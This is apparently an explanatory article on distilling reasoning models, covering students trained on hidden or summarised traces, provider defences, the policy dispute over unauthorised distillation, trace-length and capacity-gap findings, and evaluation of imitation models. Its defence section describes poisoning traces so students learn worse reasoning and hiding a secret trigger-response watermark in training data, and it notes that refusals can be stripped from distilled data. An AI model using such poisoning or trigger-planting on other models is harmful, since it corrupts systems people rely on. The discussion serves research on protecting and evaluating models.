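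The position of the summary mattered. When Kopiczko and colleagues put it inside the reasoning block, as if it were the chain of thought, the smaller student's AppWorld score fell from 34.5% to 23.4%, below the 29.2% for full reasoning. An experiment that replaces traces with summaries may therefore underestimate the summaries' value. The student still scored 29.0% when a model that could not see the reasoning wrote an explanation of each action afterwards, so much of that value did not come from the teacher's hidden text.

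They then repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model that solved 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks. The smaller student reached 35.1% when trained on Luna's actions alone and 48.2% with the summaries that OpenAI's API returns. The larger student reached 44.4% and 59.1%. With the same number of recorded attempts, both students learned more from a strong teacher whose reasoning they never saw than from a weaker one that provided its full reasoning.

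These results come from two kinds of task in which each action gets a visible response, such as an error message, that the student can reason about on its own. A maths problem gives no such feedback between the question and the answer, so the missing steps may matter more there. Kopiczko and colleagues used only text any customer can see, but they also warn that a provider's terms may restrict training on its outputs.

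### Defences that change the teacher's text

A provider that wants to show its reasoning can try to make it useless for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, did this by changing how the teacher picks each token:

$$P(v) \;\propto\; p_T(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda d(v)}$$

$$d(v) = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{worse}}(v)}{p_{\text{better}}(v)}$$

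$P(v)$ is the chance of picking token $v$ next, and $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for it. The sign $\propto$ means that the values must still be scaled to add up to one. Without the factor containing $\lambda$, the first line is ordinary random sampling from the teacher at temperature $\tau$. The added factor relies on a small stand-in for the unknown student. Savani and colleagues calculated which direction of change in the stand-in's weights raises its loss on a set of reasoning problems fastest. A small step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction gives a copy that is slightly worse at reasoning, with probabilities $p_{\text{worse}}$, and a step the other way gives a slightly better one, with probabilities $p_{\text{better}}$. Tokens that are more likely under the worse copy than under the better one get a bonus, and $\lambda$ sets its size. The resulting text is still plausible under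 the teacher's probabilities, but training on it pushes a student towards worse reasoning.

On MMLU, a teacher with 72% accuracy produced a student with 52% accuracy. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy to 40% and the teacher's by 4%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount left the student at about 52%. With antidistillation sampling, all of the provider's customers would get the less accurate answers. Choosing each token also took about twice as much computation, although a smaller stand-in model would reduce this.

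The protection may also be temporary. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter student from traces altered in this way and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. When the alteration had lowered the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the student almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces. The damage to the student lasted only when the alteration had lowered the teacher's performance by 86%. The researchers consider even a 10% loss too much for a commercial service.

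In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher reason normally and had a second model rewrite the trace before anyone saw it. The rewritten trace had to keep the correct answer and read sensibly. A model proposed rewriting instructions, and the researchers trained small students on the resulting traces and kept the instructions that harmed them most. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Paraphrasing the traces before training made the students even worse.

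The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion, and a company protecting its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting. Its customers would also read reasoning rewritten to be less instructive, which is a poor basis for checking the answer. Ma and colleagues tested their defence only against supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning undid much of the effect of antidistillation sampling, and it might do the same to their defence.

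The same technique can watermark a trace instead of spoiling it. Ma and colleagues hid an association between a secret trigger and a set response in 10% of the traces, and a student trained on them learned it. Using 20 test questions, they detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials with each of three students, and in at most 2% of trials with models that had not trained on the traces. Such a watermark could help a provider prove that someone distilled its model, though it doesn't prevent distillation.

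### The dispute over distillation

The companies' main argument concerns safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a student trained only on successful security work has no examples of refusing a dangerous request. Even when the data contains refusals, a developer can delete them, as Hartford did for Dolphin. The group also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses and that every method it lists has harmless uses, which makes abuse hard to detect.

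US agencies treat distillation as a matter of national security. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described large-scale distillation of American models as "the core" of the companies' development strategy. In April, a House committee had approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

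CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours stronger measures, gives an idea of the scale in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies, which Lambert estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 15 to 40 times as much text as OpenThoughts 3. This is how much text the companies could have collected, and it doesn't show how much their models improved. CNAS accepts that measuring the improvement directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do best on technical tests, which could come from heavy distillation or from a decision to concentrate on technical skills.

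China's embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser who made the accusation, also argued that distilled models' abilities may not last.

Others object that distillation is ordinary practice. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS notes that OpenAI has sold distillation tools to customers and that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. Much of the disagreement is over which distillation is authorised. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under a permissive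 open-source licence, so a research experiment like the one Kopiczko and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 Luna would not count.

Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages people who have no interest in distillation. In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the chain of thought is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. A summary that covers only how to format an answer would not help customers spot such problems. The provider can still read the full reasoning, but customers and outside researchers see only what it chooses to share. However, Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries can stop a model from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in its reasoning.

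The newest defences affect honest developers more directly. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra. As part of this protection, the system discards reasoning when a developer's software edits an earlier part of the conversation, for instance to shorten it. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can lower the quality of the answer.

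Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic says it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to change their software. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the legitimate requests it blocks.

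## Training the student: teacher, trace length and budget

The same reasoning traces can help one student model and harm another. Researchers disagree about whether a small student should learn from the strongest available teacher or from one with simpler reasoning. Training on long traces also uses computation that could have trained a larger student.

### Which tokens count toward the loss

Each training example contains a question, a chain of thought and an answer, but the loss can leave any of them out. *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested six combinations of these parts on Qwen3 students, using traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Half of the loss was the ordinary training loss, and the other half trained the student to match the probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model.

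On AIME problems, students did much better when the loss covered the chain of thought than when it didn't. Adding the question or the answer to the loss changed little, because the reasoning already contains most of their content. Examples in one dataset averaged about 117 tokens of question, 1,910 of reasoning and 469 of answer. The reasoning typically restated the question and ended with the answer, which the final section then summarised. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning as containing everything of substance from the question in 99 of the 100 examples checked, and from the answer in 89.

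Developers usually compute the training loss on all of the teacher's text, excluding the user's prompts. This is a safe default, and it also teaches the student to finish its reasoning and give an answer.

### Passes and updates

There is no fixed rule for the number of passes over the training data. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, made one pass over 1.3 million examples, and Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, made one over about 283,000. Studies with a few thousand maths problems made two or three, but Orca 2's developers made up to four over far larger sets.

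Passes alone don't determine how much the student changes. The training software processes a batch of examples, changes the weights once and moves on to the next batch. The number of changes, or updates, is

$$U = \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $E$ the number of passes and $B$ the number of examples behind each update. With 5,000 examples and two passes, a batch size of 2 gives 5,000 updates and a batch size of 20 gives 500. Two training runs on equally large datasets can therefore differ tenfold in how often they change the student, which turned out to matter in the dispute over the capacity gap.

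### Overfitting and endless output

An overfitted student has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Overfitting usually shows when the loss on examples held back from training starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. Chen and colleagues saved copies of the student during training and kept the one with the lowest loss on 1,000 held-back examples from each dataset.

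A developer has to compare a student's accuracy before and after training to know whether it improved, because a low training loss is not enough to show this. When Griot and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the loss ended at 0.314 with full traces and 0.289 with answers alone, because short answers are easier to predict. The student trained on answers alone nevertheless got far fewer test questions right.

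Some students also fail to stop, because training can disrupt when a model produces the special token that ends its reply. One of Griot and colleagues' students, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached the 8,192-token limit on 23.1% of test questions, although its other outputs averaged 267 tokens. The same student almost never reached the limit after LoRA training, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The 9-billion-parameter student trained on answers alone reached the limit on 99.9% of questions when all its weights could change.

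Reasoning models can also get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compared open models at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. All of them looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 had a looping rate of 76%. Students could loop far more than their teachers, which suggests that they had copied their teachers' reasoning imperfectly.

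Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also make it loop. The 32-billion-parameter student in *s1* (2025) improved markedly after training on only 1,000 traces. Blocking the token that ends the reasoning raised its AIME score further, but blocking it too often led to loops. The share of outputs that reach the length limit is therefore worth recording alongside accuracy, at the temperature the developer plans to use.

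### The dispute over the capacity gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, reported that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learn less from long traces or large teachers. They trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to problems from MATH and averaged their scores on five maths tests. For the comparison of trace length, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one was a reasoning model and wrote much longer solutions. For the comparison of teacher size, the teachers had 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. These were the Qwen students' average scores:

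| Student (billions of parameters) | Long traces (%) | Short traces (%) | Large teacher (%) | Small teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short traces were better for students with up to 3 billion parameters, but the small teacher was better only up to 1.5 billion. Some of these differences are tiny. The average weights each test equally and AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct AIME answer raises a student's average by about 0.7 points. The 7.1-point lead of short traces at 1.5 billion parameters is too large to explain this way.

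Li and colleagues suggest that small student models lack the capacity to learn long, complex reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in maths had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size, so missing knowledge may be part of the cause. The tokens whose probabilities shifted most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

Their remedy was to mix long and short traces. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone. Mixing traces from large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8%, about six points more than traces from either teacher alone.

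#### The missing baseline

Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that this comparison left out the most important score, the student's own before distillation. They repeated the experiments with the published data and code and added this baseline. In most configurations, training on the traces made the student worse at maths. Much of the table above may therefore rank the kinds of trace by how much they harmed the student.

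The students had already learned to follow instructions and solve maths problems before the experiment. Kajitsuka and colleagues list several possible causes of the decline, including forgetting, a clash of reasoning styles and teacher traces that were worse than the students' earlier training data. Performance fell less with fewer updates, which suggests that training had moved the weights too far from a good starting point, but the researchers could not separate this from the other causes.

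They also object to two features of the design. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed the extra correct solutions a stronger teacher provides. The study also included students larger than their teacher. The small teacher was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the three largest Qwen students in the table learned from a weaker model, and the 3-billion-parameter student learned from a copy of itself.

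The benefit of mixing traces came from a difference in batch size. The code used a batch size of 20 for mixed traces and 2 for a single kind, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with the same batch size in both cases, traces from the large teacher alone did as well as the mixture or better.

#### A later test with small students

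Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, retested the mixtures on two students with 3 billion parameters. Across seven tests, the Qwen student averaged 37.8% after training on short traces and 32.3% after long ones. Mixing long and short traces gave 34.6%, and mixing teachers of different sizes gave 39.1%. The Llama student's scores were in the same order. These results support the claim that small students learn better from short traces, but not the original remedy of mixing long and short traces.

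Li and colleagues tested their students by always picking the most probable token, the setting most likely to cause loops, which could have penalised students trained on long traces. Lan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and still found short traces better, which helps to rule out the setting as the explanation. Their main results do not include the students' scores before training, however, so they don't show whether either kind of trace improved the students.

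Lan and colleagues' own method looks for traces between the two extremes. They averaged the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family in different proportions, which gave teachers whose solutions ranged from long to short. For each problem, they then chose the correct solution $R$ with the highest score

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,(1-U_i)^4}{\sum_i S_i}$$

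$S_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it. $U_i$ is the total probability the student gave to tokens it ranked as more likely than token $i$. A solution scores well if its surprising tokens are still among the student's top candidates. This method raised the Qwen student's average to 40.2% and the Llama student's from 30.7% with short traces to 32.9%.

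#### When a stronger teacher is worth choosing

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks where distillation should help, because the teachers, given worked examples, outscored the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. They let each teacher contribute every problem it solved, and used students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all smaller than their teachers.

Distillation consistently improved the students on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size (14 and 72 billion parameters), and on 10 when they differed in trace length. If there is a capacity gap, the weaker teacher should be better for the smallest students, and its lead should shrink as students grow. That pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks with teachers of different sizes, but in only 2 of the 10 with traces of different lengths. In the earlier maths experiments, trace length had mattered more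 than teacher size.

Averaged over all 15 tasks and four student sizes, the choice of teacher and trace length made little difference. Students of the smaller teacher scored 67.5% and students of the larger one 68.0%. Students trained on short traces scored 68.1% and those trained on long traces 69.1%. The advice to prefer a much stronger teacher is based mainly on results from two tasks, alphabetical sorting and completing a sequence of brackets.

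On the bracket task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems, and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by an average of 18.5 points. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.3 points. Most of the stronger teacher's advantage came from supplying a larger number of correct traces rather than better explanations of each problem.

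A student's starting score affects how training changes its accuracy. On multi-step arithmetic, the 0.5-billion-parameter student rose from 27% to between 58% and 89%, depending on the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student started at 95% and ended between 73% and 96%. On counting objects, the larger student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%. Each task had only about 100 test questions and most results come from a single run, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance.

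### Shorter traces from the same teacher

Some of the length of long traces comes from repetition and abandoned ideas, which a developer can remove before training. Griot and colleagues collected 283,335 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B and 281,911 from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Most of the questions were medical, and the rest covered maths, science and everyday knowledge. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote each trace more briefly. The rewritten traces averaged 8.6% to 21.0% of the original length, depending on the teacher and the rewriting model.

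They trained four students on the full traces and on the short versions. As a further comparison, they cut off each full Qwen trace at the length of Ministral's version and kept the answer. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter student with the Qwen teacher:

| Training text | Training tokens (millions) | Training time (hours) | All tests (%) | Maths tests (%) | Average output (tokens) |
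|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 635 | 3.3 | 86.6 | 95.4 | 1,814 |
| Rewritten by Llama | 102 | 1.0 | 83.4 | 92.1 | 223 |
| Rewritten by Ministral | 74 | 0.8 | 81.7 | 89.5 | 232 |
| Cut off at Ministral's length | 74 | 0.4 | 83.0 | 61.5 | 370 |
| Answers only | 24 | 0.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 8,188 |

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student and both teachers. For this student, rewriting the traces lowered accuracy by three to five points, reduced training time by about 70% or more, and shortened the student's own outputs to about an eighth of their length. Shorter outputs save computation on every question the student answers, so they may be worth more than the shorter training.

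Students trained on cut-off traces scored almost as well overall as those trained on rewritten ones, but the gap was larger in maths. The overall score hides much of the damage because most of the tests were multiple choice. A maths trace that stops before the solution leaves out steps the student needs.

Rewriting the traces helped one student with maths. The 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 67.1% of the problems after training on full Qwen traces and 70.2% after training on Llama's rewritten versions. With full traces, it often hit the output limit before it reached an answer. Rewriting lowered scores most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points for the three larger students, probably because medical traces contain many facts and little repetition.

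Full traces worked best even for the student with 0.8 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. The experiments differ in several ways, including the subjects and the number of examples, which was about 50 times larger here. A small student may need far more than a few thousand long traces to benefit from them.

#### Keeping only the first half

Cutting traces can work if enough of the reasoning remains. Chen and colleagues trained students of 4 and 8 billion parameters on only the first half of each example's tokens. The students kept about 91% of the AIME accuracy they reached with full examples, though this ranged from 75% to 99% across datasets and students. Training time and the number of calculations both fell by about half. For one student, peak memory fell from 68.2 to 36.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheaper graphics processor.

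Keeping the second half gave clearly worse results. In a sample of traces, the first correct derivation of the answer appeared near the middle, and much of what followed was checking and restating. Griot and colleagues' cut-off traces kept only about a tenth of the tokens, so they may have done so badly in maths because they ended before the answer was derived. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters barely improved on their pre-distillation baselines at any trace length, so shorter traces reduced the cost of training that had little effect.

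A model can also learn to answer from an interrupted chain of thought. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) showed a model only part of its reasoning and trained it to give the answer it would have given after all of it. The teacher and student were the same size, and the loss covered only the answer. With 256 tokens for reasoning, Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 86.3%. With 8,192 tokens, its GSM8K score fell by about a point, and its score on a harder maths set fell from 34.2% to 24.2%.

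### Long traces or a larger student

Shortening the traces reduces the computation needed to train a student of a given size. Traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, according to Boizard and colleagues, so a developer could instead use the same computation to train a larger student on short answers.

They tested this trade with a single teacher, Qwen3-235B, which can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. The teacher answered each question both ways, and they trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on either the short answers or the long reasoning. These are the average scores after training on 1.3 million general questions:

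| Student (billions of parameters) | Open-ended maths, short answers (%) | Open-ended maths, long reasoning (%) | General multiple choice, short answers (%) | General multiple choice, long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

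At equal size, students trained on long reasoning beat those trained on short answers in 28 of 40 comparisons across two training sets. On open-ended maths, a 3-billion-parameter student with long reasoning beat a 14-billion-parameter one with short answers. Even the smallest student gained from long reasoning, but when trained on 300,000 maths examples instead, it did worse with long reasoning in every group of tests. This again suggests that the capacity gap depends on the amount and kind of data.

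At equal computation, the result mostly reversed in favour of students trained on short answers. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter one trained on reasoning, with a fifth of the training computation. On open-ended maths, it matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning student with 1.6 times less training computation. Reasoning students also took more computation to run, because their outputs were 7 to 15 times as long as those of equal-sized students trained on short answers. Small reasoning students were especially wasteful, because their traces were up to twice as long when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

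Boizard and colleagues are less clear about larger students. One passage says that no student trained on reasoning matched one trained on short answers that used as much computation. Another says that reasoning becomes the better use of computation on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters, though this may rely partly on curves they fitted to the five sizes. At that scale, long reasoning at least comes close to matching short answers for the same computation, and it lets a developer use a smaller model where memory is scarce.

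Training on short answers first and then on long reasoning for the last quarter of the examples gave most of the gain in accuracy on open-ended tasks. Students trained on a shuffled mix with 25% to 50% long reasoning improved at maths and still wrote short outputs. Above 50%, they switched to long reasoning for everything.

### A token budget with round numbers

The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Boizard and colleagues' formula counts the calculations in training. If one ignores the terms that grow with the square of the text's length, it comes to roughly

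$$C \approx 6 \times P \times T$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens the student processes in training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 questions and can afford one pass for a 3-billion-parameter student on traces of 4,000 tokens each. That makes 400 million tokens and about 7.2 billion billion calculations. If a short answer takes 400 tokens, the same budget could also pay for these options:

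| Training text for 100,000 questions | Total tokens (millions) | Largest student the budget can train (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 400 | 3 |
| First half of each long trace | 200 | 6 |
| Short answers for 75,000 questions, long traces for 25,000 | 130 | about 9 |
| Traces rewritten to a fifth of their length | 80 | 15 |
| Short answers | 40 | 30 |

The developer could also keep the 3-billion-parameter student and train it on short answers to a million questions. Once trained, the 30-billion-parameter student with 400-token answers needs about as many calculations per question as the 3-billion-parameter student with 4,000-token answers. The larger student takes up ten times as much memory and may have to run on several processors, but it would probably answer sooner because it writes a tenth as many tokens.

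The table leaves out the cost of the data. If the teacher's output cost $5 per million tokens, the long traces would cost up to $2,000 and the short answers up to $200. The rewritten traces would cost as much as the originals, plus the cost of running a second model to rewrite them. The calculation also leaves out accuracy, which the developer has to measure on the intended task.

### The choices and the evidence for each

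| Choice | Reasons for it | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the student as it is | Distillation often made students worse when they could already do the task | It gives up large gains where the teacher is far ahead; a lead of 30 points is a rough guide |
| Use the strongest teacher | It solves more of the questions, so it supplies more correct traces | Students of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer sometimes learn more from a smaller teacher |
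| Train on full traces | They gave the highest accuracy in the largest comparison, even for a 0.8-billion-parameter student | They cost the most in training and use, and small students did worse with a few thousand of them |
| Rewrite the traces more briefly | Training takes 2 to 8 times less time, and the student's outputs become much shorter | Accuracy usually falls by several points, most of all in medicine |
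| Keep the first half of each example | It halves the training cost and keeps about 91% of the accuracy | The evidence covers only maths and students of 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Train a larger student on short answers | It is usually the better use of computation, especially for multiple-choice questions | It needs more memory and loses its advantage on open-ended tasks from about 7 billion parameters |
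| Train on short answers, then on some long traces | A quarter of long traces gave most of the gain on open-ended tasks | The smallest students did not gain on general multiple-choice questions |

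## Measuring the gain over open models

Comparing students with one another doesn't show whether any of them improved on the open model it was trained from. In the spring of 2023, many people assumed they had. Vicuna's developers rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and other projects reported similar results. That May, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built a series of imitation models to check such claims and reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

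### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The data came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

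On tests with fixed answers, however, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Gudibande and colleagues used three such tests: MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer) and HumanEval (small programming tasks). Training on more ChatGPT data didn't help, but starting from a larger model steadily raised the scores.

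The raters had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when it was given the same question again. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 99% after training on only 20 million tokens.

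One prompt was about how actor-critic algorithms, a family of learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. The student's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. But it included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker without training in the subject is unlikely to notice the error.

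The students did improve when the training data resembled the test. Gudibande and colleagues took ten questions from the Natural Questions validation set, repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them and asked for similar ones, and collected 6,000 questions with answers. These were the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B (%) | LLaMA 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
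| None | 17 | 20 |
| Mixed ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

The narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. The mixed conversations, which were far more numerous, lowered both models' scores.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, since pretraining covered roughly a thousand times as much text. They thought matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take an enormous imitation dataset, more varied and of higher quality than any that existed, so they recommended improving the base models instead. They acknowledged that ChatGPT might have seen some test questions in training, which would inflate its scores, and that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

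### Orca's answer

Orca appeared in June 2023. Its developers compared the 13-billion-parameter model with Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and open-ended questions. Orca beat Vicuna by a wide margin on the first two and came close to ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, but trailed GPT-4.

This was a real challenge to the May study, because BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval have fixed answers and a confident tone earns nothing on them. Vicuna was also a reasonable opponent in one respect, since both models started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. In most other respects their training differed:

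| | Vicuna-13B | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | About 70,000 conversations | About 6 million answers |
| Teacher | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 |
| Questions | Whatever users had asked | Tasks from FLAN-v2 |
| Request to explain | Only if a user made one | Varied system messages |

Orca's lead could therefore come from the explanations, the amount of data, the stronger teacher or the questions, and the comparison with Vicuna can't separate their effects. Other experiments give some idea of how much each could matter.

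An experiment by Guha and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of explanations. They trained a student model twice, once on 12,000 reasoning traces and once on the same traces without the passages in which the teacher reconsiders its work. Removing those passages cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, and the student's average score on four tests of maths, science and programming fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. The questions and the teacher stayed the same, so the removed reasoning accounted for about half the student's score. However, these traces were much longer than Orca's explanations, and the tests were ones where written steps help most.

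Orca had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, but the amount of data alone can't explain much of its gain, since Gudibande and colleagues increased their data 500-fold and saw no improvement on the benchmarks. The amount may matter more when the data is suitable, as it did for Guha and colleagues, whose scores kept rising up to about a million traces.

GPT-4 wrote only a sixth of the answers Orca trained on, though Orca trained on those last. Guha and colleagues found that the best-scoring teacher didn't produce the best student, even though stronger models are usually better at explaining.

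FLAN-v2 consists largely of public question-answering and reasoning datasets, which resemble BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval far more than chat logs do. The result with 6,000 Natural Questions imitations suggests that the choice of questions could account for a good part of the gain.

Using Vicuna as the reference is also a problem. Training on shared conversations lowered the LLaMA models' scores on Natural Questions by 5 to 7 points, and Vicuna learned from the same kind of data. If Vicuna also lost accuracy on exam questions, Orca's lead over it is larger than Orca's gain over the original LLaMA.

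### GPT-4 as the judge

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Orca's developers had GPT-4 grade the answers, which is much cheaper than hiring people. Gudibande and colleagues had also tried this and found that GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as crowd workers' ratings. Both hardly changed as the students received more training data, but rose with the size of the starting model. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answers slightly more often than people did.

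GPT-4's agreement with the crowd workers is weak evidence that it judges well, because the workers had been rating style above accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues thought GPT-4 might share this bias. Since it agrees with the workers, it probably misses many of the same factual errors.

Orca's open-ended ratings have a further problem, because GPT-4 was both the judge and the teacher. A student trained on a million of GPT-4's answers will have adopted some of their layout, length and tone. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers that read like its own, it will overrate such a student, even compared with a more accurate model that writes differently. We can't tell from the ratings how large this effect was, so they are weaker evidence for Orca than the results on the two tests with fixed answers.

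A developer can reduce the problem by using a judge from another company and giving the judge a checked reference answer. Gudibande and colleagues recommended expert raters and deliberately difficult prompts, because a model that writes fluently but lacks knowledge can still do well on easy ones.

### Students of reasoning models

The next large test of distillation came in January 2025 from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used no reinforcement learning on the students, in order to show what distillation alone could do. The table gives some of the results on AIME 2024, on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems:

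| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024. Guo and colleagues called this remarkable, but the student didn't lead on every test. On science questions it scored only about nine points above blind guessing. On LiveCodeBench its score was half of GPT-4o's, though it had a higher rating on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces (954 against 759).

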